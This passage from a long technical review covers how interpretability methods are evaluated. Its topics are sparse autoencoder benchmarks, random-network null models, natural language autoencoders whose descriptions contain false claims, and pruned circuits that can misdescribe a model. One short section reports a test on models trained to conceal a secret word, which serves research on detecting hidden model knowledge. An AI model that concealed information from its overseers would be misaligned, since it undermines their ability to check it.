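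In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. Explained variance alone would not have shown this difference.

These percentages count every feature equally, but the SAEs found mostly the common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If the aim is to describe typical activations, the three weaker designs did better than "7 to 9%" suggests, but their dictionaries still omit nearly half of what occurs and remain far behind TopK. A feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs hardly affects the average error, so the training objective barely rewards an SAE for learning it,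 even if a safety researcher is looking for that feature.

In another version of the experiment, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so an ordinary SAE could recover the features from this data. The other three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67 and recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

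With absorption or a low L0, the correct dictionary scores worse than the wrong one. Here, by contrast, the true directions would reproduce every activation exactly if the encoder chose the right 20 each time. It can't always do so, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap considerably, but TopK's success suggests that the other designs stopped at poor solutions that a better search might have avoided. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did well because its stricter limit leaves less room for alternatives. That is plausible but a little odd, because the true number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only BatchTopK can adjust to that variation, not TopK.

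Real features are correlated, and a language model has far more than 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, and they present the result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A dictionary can have an explained variance of 0.7 and still be mostly wrong, but the experiment can't show how often that happens in language models.

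### Better reconstruction with worse features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and somewhat more realistic benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and a wide range of frequencies. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably also has more features than any SAE has latents. The benchmark compares directions and also measures whether each latent is active when its feature is.

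Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, although their explained variance was poor. A design called Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly. It selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its latents matched the true features less closely. Every other design reconstructed the activations less well. With more overlap, there are more ways to build a vector out of a few wrong directions, and a flexible encoder can find them. Similarly, the flexible maps in causal abstraction could fit an algorithm to a network that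 didn't use it.

Matryoshka SAEs led in SynthSAEBench but were among the three weak designs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. SynthSAEBench didn't include plain TopK, and its SAEs are too small for the full set of features, so it mainly tests recovery of the common ones. Its hierarchies could also favor Matryoshka, which is made for hierarchies, though Matryoshka still led when the researchers varied their depth. In both tests, explained variance was a poor way to choose between designs, but the results don't settle which design to choose.

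Even the best SAE in SynthSAEBench scored well below simple linear classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels. The classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.974, so a linear method could recover the information. The concepts in this data are directions by construction, and the SAEs still mixed them up. This weakens a common defense of SAEs, that they fail because language models may not store concepts as directions.

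### Training on the model's output

Reconstruction error weights all directions equally, so an SAE can use latents to capture variation that has no effect on the rest of the network and miss a small signal that changes the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Dan Braun, Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the sparsity penalty but replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when it runs on the reconstructions. Their end-to-end SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents, and the latents were no harder to interpret.

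The argument for this objective is that a mechanism consists of things that affect the output. An explanation of GPT-2's behaviour can, for example, leave out variation along the disconnected MLP directions that misled the search for an alignment. But the objective is close to loss recovered, so a high loss recovered is no longer independent evidence that an SAE trained this way is good. The objective also doesn't require the SAE to reproduce the activations. Suppose the rest of a network uses only the sum of two activations. If they are 3 and 1 and the SAE outputs 0 and 4, the squared error is 18, but the network's output is the same and the objective does not penalize the error.

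In a deep network, the altered activations may also reach the right output by a different route through the later layers. To reduce this risk, Braun and colleagues trained another version that is also penalized when activations in later layers differ from the originals. It kept most of the improvement while following the model's normal processing more closely. This repair is reasonable because it gives training fewer ways to get the right output for the wrong reason, but activations can match at every layer and still be divided into the wrong latents. The sparsity penalty still rewards absorption, because one merged latent for "snake" produces exactly the same activations as the two correct ones.

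### Skipping a step

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a computation instead of a single state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes the total prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. Researchers then trace connections between latents to get a graph of how the model arrived at an answer.

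*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2025) argues that this objective rewards leaving out intermediate steps. For example, a model might be asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An early MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and a later MLP turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder needs two active latents, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single early latent that detects "Dallas", adds "Texas" to the early MLP's output and adds "Austin" to the later one's. Both predictions are still exact, but the penalty is lower because only one latent is active. The graph would have a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, even though the model gets "Austin" from "Texas".

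There are still good reasons to use the cross-layer design. Models often build up the same feature over several layers, and an ordinary transcoder would then need a nearly identical latent in each, which makes the graph long and repetitive. The shortcut also requires more latents. With a separate step for Texas, one latent can serve Dallas, Houston and every other Texan city, while the shortcut needs a different latent for each city to produce the capital directly, and a dictionary of limited size doesn't have room for many of these.

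In practice, the graph sometimes keeps the intermediate step. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied almost the same question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a cross-layer transcoder on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their graph included Texas. When they replaced the Texas latents' contribution with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence for the step because they intervened on the original model, not just its imitation. But researchers can only test latents that the graph includes, so the method doesn't help with steps the graph leaves out.

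### Whether the gains carry over to practical tasks

In Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did better on practical tests than their reconstruction scores suggested. SynthSAEBench found the same pattern using known features, which makes it less likely that the practical tests were misleading for this design.

But the practical tests are also proxies, and some are bad. Chanin scored several SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at regular intervals during training. A sensible score should rise as the SAE learns. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, then measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation checks that ablating the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class but not the others. When these tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell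 during training. At its standard setting of ten latents, spurious correlation removal still gave falling scores for two of the four SAEs. Its scores on synthetic data were also negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test ablated many latents.

The other tests could distinguish very different SAEs but often couldn't distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably detected a difference among them. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL. The rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but 0.08 for the similar variants, so which variant came out best depended mostly on which test a researcher ran.

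This helps explain why people keep using reconstruction error, which distinguished between SAEs more clearly than any practical test. It is precise, takes little compute and is available at every step of training, but the synthetic experiments give little reason to trust its rankings. Sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable alternative, probably in part because it averages over so many concepts. But it only covers concepts that somebody has labeled, and the model does not necessarily use every concept that can be read from a latent.

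Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, since David Chanin co-wrote the work on absorption, hedging, L0 and SynthSAEBench, as well as the audit. Korznikov and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction, and also found that SAEs with partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several of the practical tests.

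## 2025 and 2026: untrained models and random dictionaries earn similar scores

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the true features of a real language model, but they can measure the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing learned to find. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way in 2018, using a classifier with random weights as the null model. Since 2025, several groups have run similar tests on SAEs.

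Suppose a dictionary has an auto-interpretability score of 0.90. If null models typically score 0.50, learning probably accounts for most of the difference. If they typically score 0.88, then 0.90 is weak evidence of learning, because regularities in the text or an easy test can produce nearly the same score. The dictionary may still have learned a lot, but the score doesn't show it, and maximizing the score does little to select dictionaries that learned more.

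An SAE experiment has two trained parts, the language model and the SAE, and researchers can randomize either one. Training an SAE normally on a randomized model tests whether the score depends on what the model learned. An SAE that scores high in this test may still describe the random model correctly. Keeping the trained model and fixing part of the SAE at random values tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

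### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model. They used language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and start by converting each token to a vector, its embedding. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each original model and on three random versions of it:

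- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the weights it replaced
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.

The experiments also included a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The vectors for "dog" then had nothing in common from one occurrence to the next, so no latent could reliably respond to the word.

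In Heap and colleagues' auto-interpretability test, a language model uses a latent's description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are ones that activate the latent. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Explained variance was also much more similar between trained and random models than between either and the control.

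In the 70-million-parameter model, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear gap. But the score was least informative for large models, which are the ones researchers mostly want to explain.

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to have simpler latents, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If a share pᵢ of a latent's total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

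H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A latent that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, so their latents were mostly detectors for one or a few tokens. A detector for "dog" probably scores well because it is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict. However, the noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy is not in itself a sign of quality.

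Loss recovered doesn't work for this comparison. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Setting one layer's activations to zero or replacing them with reconstructions hardly changes that loss. The formula then divides one number near zero by another, so the result is meaningless.

### Whether the random model has something to find

A random network may preserve real structure in the text, and an SAE may then describe that structure correctly. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Write the activations as x = Dz + noise, with the feature directions in D and their mostly zero strengths in z. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

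Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths z are the same. An SAE that recovers z from a random layer is working correctly, but we cannot conclude from its readable latents that the model had learned those concepts.

The network itself may also contribute. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and found that SAEs could reconstruct its outputs with few active latents, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The outputs for noise were only slightly less sparse than the outputs for data made of sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is more important in language models.

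If the structure comes from the text, the overlap should be smaller for data whose useful concepts are not also the sparse ones. In chess, for example, a knight fork is a useful concept but need not appear in the input as a rare, separate item the way an unusual word does. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. This result fits the explanation, but text and chess are too different for the comparison to confirm it.

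### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the dictionary instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

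Their abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing is measured with the RAVEL test, which moves some of the latent activations for "Tokyo" into the representation of "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

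The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The frozen decoder appears twice because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions in two ways.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
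| Frozen decoder, drawn to resemble activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, drawn uniformly | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, drawn uniformly | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline achieves all the figures in the abstract. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from a frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on causal editing. The 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 on sparse probing. The researchers drew the better frozen decoder's directions from a distribution fitted to Gemma's real activations, so it isn't entirely random. With uniform directions, explained variance drops from 0.57 to 0.43.

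The soft-frozen decoder still learns, because each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its random start before their cosine similarity falls below 0.8. At that limit, the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction that training chose. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than one chance in 10³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the starting directions. A latent is therefore very unlikely to match the feature closely, but many latents could still turn partway towards it.

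The limit of 0.8 was chosen after observing a JumpReLU SAE during ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still near their random starts. If directions never move much further in ordinary training, an ordinary SAE is about as random as the baseline. That would be a serious criticism of SAEs, but it would also explain why the two score alike and make the baseline a poor null model.

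The fully frozen decoders are a better test of the headline claim, and they did much worse on two of the scores. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.57, or 0.58 for JumpReLU. In single runs at L0s of 160 and above, causal editing scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Even these lower editing scores overstate how well the edits worked, because the RAVEL score averages the test's two parts. An edit that changes nothing gets 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for preserving the others, so it scores about 0.5. In layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored only 0.51 and the frozen decoders 0.49, which suggests that there was almost nothing for the test to measure there.

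The auto-interpretability score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, in a test where guessing gives 0.5. The score therefore does separate ordinary latents from latents with random activation patterns.

Across layers, models and baselines, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20, so "match" overstates how well the baselines did. Still, the baselines did well enough to cast doubt on the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, so that directions could turn by only 18 degrees, causal editing fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Latents whose directions are mostly random can evidently support most of the editing that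 a trained SAE can. On sparse probing, even the frozen encoder scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some latents will correlate with almost any concept by luck, just as the best of 1,000 equally good circuits will seem better than the rest.

Korznikov and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that TopK's near-perfect recovery of artificial features was peculiar to the artificial data. They draw this conclusion because frozen TopK SAEs were also competitive on Gemma, but if these scores can't show whether an SAE has recovered the features, they aren't evidence that TopK failed to recover them on Gemma.

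### Agreement between seeds

If the model's features determine the dictionary, SAEs trained from different random seeds should learn the same latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tests this by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of directions from two dictionaries. A latent has a counterpart if its highest similarity to any latent in the other dictionary exceeds 0.7. A stricter version pairs the latents one to one, separately for the encoder and the decoder, and requires both pairings to agree.

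This measure also needs a null model, because a large random dictionary will contain a latent fairly similar to any given direction. The best match has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 for random dictionaries with 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, and about 0.09 for those with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. An average similarity of 0.35 would therefore be no better than chance in the smaller space but well above chance in the larger one.

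*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares each reproducibility measure with its value for random dictionaries. In runs with limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the directions more similar across seeds, but similarity in when latents are active and what they do lagged behind. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levels off could therefore produce a dictionary whose directions depend almost entirely on the seed.

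Disagreement between seeds isn't always a failure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface forms of words. In artificial data where some features occupied several dimensions, the SAEs could find the right subspace each time but divide it into latents differently, so only the subspace was a real finding.

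Agreement between seeds doesn't prove a dictionary is correct either. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so the same wrong latents may well recur across seeds. But comparing seeds would probably expose the soft-frozen dictionaries. If two latents start at right angles and both turn as far as they can towards the same feature, their cosine similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the cutoff of 0.7.

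### One description for many latents

A latent can recur reliably, have a high auto-interpretability score, and still have a description that fits dozens of other latents equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked for such cases among 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared theirs with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents at 18 places in the two models.

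Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average. That leaves 2.85 bits, so a reader who knows only the label typically can't tell which of about seven latents it refers to.

The auto-interpretability test doesn't penalize this, because it examines one latent at a time. Suppose two latents are both labeled "chess", but one responds to chess openings and the other to chess endgames. The passages that activate each latent are about chess, and the random passages in the test almost never are, so a language model given only the label will get nearly every passage right for both. "Chess openings" would describe the first latent better, but it would hardly score higher. McCann proves the limiting case, that two latents with the same label and the same activity on the test passages must get the same score. He argues that a language model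 under pressure to score well will drift towards general labels that fit a whole group of latents.

The 82.1% probably overstates the problem. A model may represent plural nouns in several layers, and two models may both represent them, so some of the repetition is accurate. More than half of the repeated labels span at least two layers. Nearly all the common labels are also about grammatical number and gender, so this collection has more near-duplicates than a random sample of latents would. But nine latents labelled "he" and ten labelled "she" come from a single place each. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse, but he didn't measure any. The human labels average three words, and a language model could easily write longer ones.

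McCann's remedy is a discrimination score, which compares each latent f with several neighbours that are often active on the same texts. For each neighbour g, a language model is given f's description and pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. It judges which text is more likely to activate f, and the score is the share of pairs it gets right. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as the ordinary one. McCann has published the procedure but no results from it. He also suggests an alternative that needs less computation, which is to divide the ordinary score by the number of latents with the same label. This would be easy to cheat, since "plural nouns 1" and "plural nouns 2" are different labels.

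### Descriptions trained to reconstruct activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with the dictionary and train the text itself. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and predicts the activation. Training minimizes

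average ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²,

so it rewards the verbalizer for any text from which the reconstructor can recover h. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to have anything to do with the content of h. They keep it readable by first training both copies on text summaries that Claude wrote, and by penalizing the verbalizer for straying too far from that starting point.

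The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance, and their descriptions became more informative during training, but they also contained false claims. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore checked conclusions against evidence other than the reconstruction score. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's completion changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". This shows that the word "rabbit" in the description corresponds to something the model uses, but the check covers only the words that researchers choose to edit.

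*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests more directly whether low reconstruction error requires true descriptions. The experiment repeated the training on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The resulting system explained 68% of the variance, although 99.3% of its claims were false. A system that started from honest summaries explained 70%, and its share of true claims still fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. When every summary ended with the same useless sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage, training removed it from the descriptions within 100 steps. But false statements that vary with the input can help the reconstructor, and training left nearly all of them in place.

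The descriptions may score well because they usually quote the last token correctly. A system trained to write only about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so the rest of the description contributes little. The false claims may also act as a code, like L2X's single pixels, if Claude tends to make similar false claims about similar texts.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained such systems on three models and scored the descriptions' usefulness and truth separately. To measure usefulness, they asked a language model questions that it had to answer from a description alone. For example, it might have to say who lent a book, first from the description of a text in which Alice lent it to Bob, then from the description of a text in which Bob lent it to Alice. The researchers compared the two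 answers. During training, the descriptions made it easier to tell such texts apart, but by the end, the texts did not support 78% to 84% of the descriptions' claims. One text gave a man's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but its description called him "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These names preserve some of the letters, which could well help the reconstructor.

An index that combined false claims with writing defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with reconstruction quality during training. This is limited evidence of a link between them, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. The test also counts a claim as unsupported if it isn't in the text so far, so a correct statement that the model is planning to write "rabbit" would fail.

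Lek and colleagues think that part of the trouble is that the objective considers only one prediction per description. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose that an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of right and left is zero, just like the average of all four. The lowest possible error is 2 either way, so the description earns no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" settles the matter. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, while false claims increased less and the writing had fewer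 defects. It still rewards prediction and not truth, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge.

Critics of these methods also suspect that a verbalizer may just reconstruct the text the model is reading and ignore everything else in the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which versions of the same model, each trained to conceal a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), read the same text. The descriptions named the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Since the text was identical, the differences between the descriptions must have come from the activations.

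### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there. In the paper's example, a classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent from the activations of a language model with random weights.

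The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty and a test against null models. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Instead of randomizing all the weights, researchers can redraw a single block of the network, shuffle the labels, or use a checkpoint from early in training, and each choice rules out a different alternative. Keeping the trained embeddings while randomizing everything else, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, tests whether the embeddings already contain the information.

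The paper also asks researchers to specify three things before they search: which questions the explanation should answer about the network, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The risk of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the error measure. If the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1, the interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e). The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest risk. If several incompatible ones tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

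A null model doesn't break ties between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of one XOR network, and these would still be tied even if every random network scored zero. More demanding questions can break some ties, and so can a narrower set of candidates, although that narrowing is an assumption rather than a finding. Under the proposal, a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that researchers report their choice.

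## 2025 and 2026: pruning finds small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model

Researchers can test a circuit search the way they test an SAE, by running it on a random, untrained network. Image researchers had in effect done this with learned masks by 2020, although they weren't studying interpretability. They found that just choosing which parts of a random network to keep can make it quite good at a task.

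### Masks on random weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that turn random networks into working image classifiers by removing some weights and leaving the rest at their random values. A masked network correctly classified 86% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 41% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) learned a mask for a much larger random network. The part the mask kept was smaller than ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, but matched the accuracy ResNet-34 reaches after ordinary training on ImageNet.

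The lottery ticket hypothesis is a better-known but weaker claim about subnetworks. Under this hypothesis, a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match it after they are trained. In the mask experiments, the subnetwork's weights are not trained, so all the learning is in the choice of what to keep.

A mask is therefore a set of learned parameters, and it can be large. Edge Pruning has a switch for each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. When a circuit does its task well, the ability may come from the trained weights, the mask, or both, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

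### Errors that cancel

A mask can also produce the right output by removing components whose effects cancel. Suppose four components contribute +2, +2, +1 and −2 to an output of 3. If a search keeps the first and third and sets the others to zero, the output is still 3, so the circuit gets a perfect score with half the components. But both omitted components matter in the full model, where removing only the second lowers the output to 1 and removing only the fourth raises it to 5. Keeping the second and third also gives 3, so whether the first component looks essential or irrelevant depends on which of the two circuits the search returns.

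Ablating with averages instead of zeros doesn't rule this out, because the two components' deviations from their averages can also cancel. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe the general case, in which two components can be removed together but not separately. They count both as important, and they train their method to withstand many combinations of removals, including combinations chosen to do damage.

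Such coincidences become common as the number of components grows. Thirty components have about 30 million subsets of size 10. Suppose each component's contribution is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target output is 3. The sum of ten contributions has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16, so it has about a 0.0016 chance of falling within 0.01 of the target. We should expect around 48,000 subsets to match the target this closely by luck.

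Subsets are less likely to match by chance when the prompts are more varied. If a subset must also match a second target of the same size, on a kind of prompt where the contributions are unrelated to those on the first, the expected number of matching subsets falls from 48,000 to about 78. A third such kind of prompt reduces it to about 0.1. Real contributions are correlated across prompts, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a narrow task with two kinds of prompt constrains a mask very little. A search that requires only the right answer, not a close match to a particular number, will accept far more subsets.

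### Transformers with few weights

One way to make circuits easier to find is to train a model with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With only a few connections per neuron, the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

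They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their circuits are much finer than those made of attention heads. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning method learns a switch for every node and freezes the nodes it switches off at their average over the training data. It minimizes

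task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where the task loss is the circuit's loss on the right answers and c sets the price of a node. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

Unlike Edge Pruning's objective, this one doesn't use the full model's output, so it rewards a circuit for doing the task even if the circuit does it differently from the model.

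The procedure has other degrees of freedom. After choosing the nodes, the researchers rescale and shift the circuit's logits to fit the task, because its confidence is often badly off. They say it is unclear whether this is principled. They also make 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task, using a program that adjusts the settings as it goes, and report that results improve dramatically towards the end.

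At the same task loss, the circuits this method found in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those it found in dense models of similar ability. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. This shows that the circuits contain something the models need, but it doesn't show that the circuits are complete or that they use their nodes as the models do.

### Reading the circuits

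Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

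Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text to represent nesting depth, and a second head applies a threshold to that average. If this description is right, the model should write only one closing bracket after a very long nested list, because the open brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average should fall below the threshold. The intact model made this mistake, and dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list also made the model write two closing brackets.

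These predictions are the best evidence in the paper because they concern inputs unlike those used in the search, and the researchers tested the one about long lists on the whole model, where a mask can't improve the result. But the researchers chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and the bracket circuit needed extra work. For example, two attention layers write nearly the same signal to one place in the residual stream, so the researchers removed the second and scaled up the first. To check that the second was redundant, they replaced it in the full model with a rescaled copy of the first. The loss on ordinary Python code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the second layer's signal to zero. The copy therefore prevents most of the increase in loss, but more than a sixth of it remains.

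### The argument that averages are safe

Gao and colleagues considered whether their ablation could inflate a circuit's score. Replacing many activations with averages may put a network in a state it never normally reaches. They argue that this should harm performance much more often than it helps, so the scores are unlikely to overstate how interpretable the models are.

This argument would be convincing if the nodes had been chosen at random. In the example with 30 components, a random subset has only about a 1 in 600 chance of matching the target by luck. But a pruning method compares subsets by their scores and returns one of the best, which favors the rare subsets in which the errors help. Ablation may therefore have a different effect in the selected circuit than it usually does.

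Gao and colleagues had a good reason for using averages rather than values from a paired prompt, though. Swapping in values from a paired prompt hides whatever the two prompts share, as it did with the positions in X-Proportion. In a task about whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts use the same variable name, so the search can leave out the part of the circuit that copies it. They found that swapping made good scores easier to get but gave unsatisfying circuits. They also tried replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values drawn at random from the training data. Their circuits did much worse on this test, and they acknowledge that averages are not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

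### A circuit for a nonsense task

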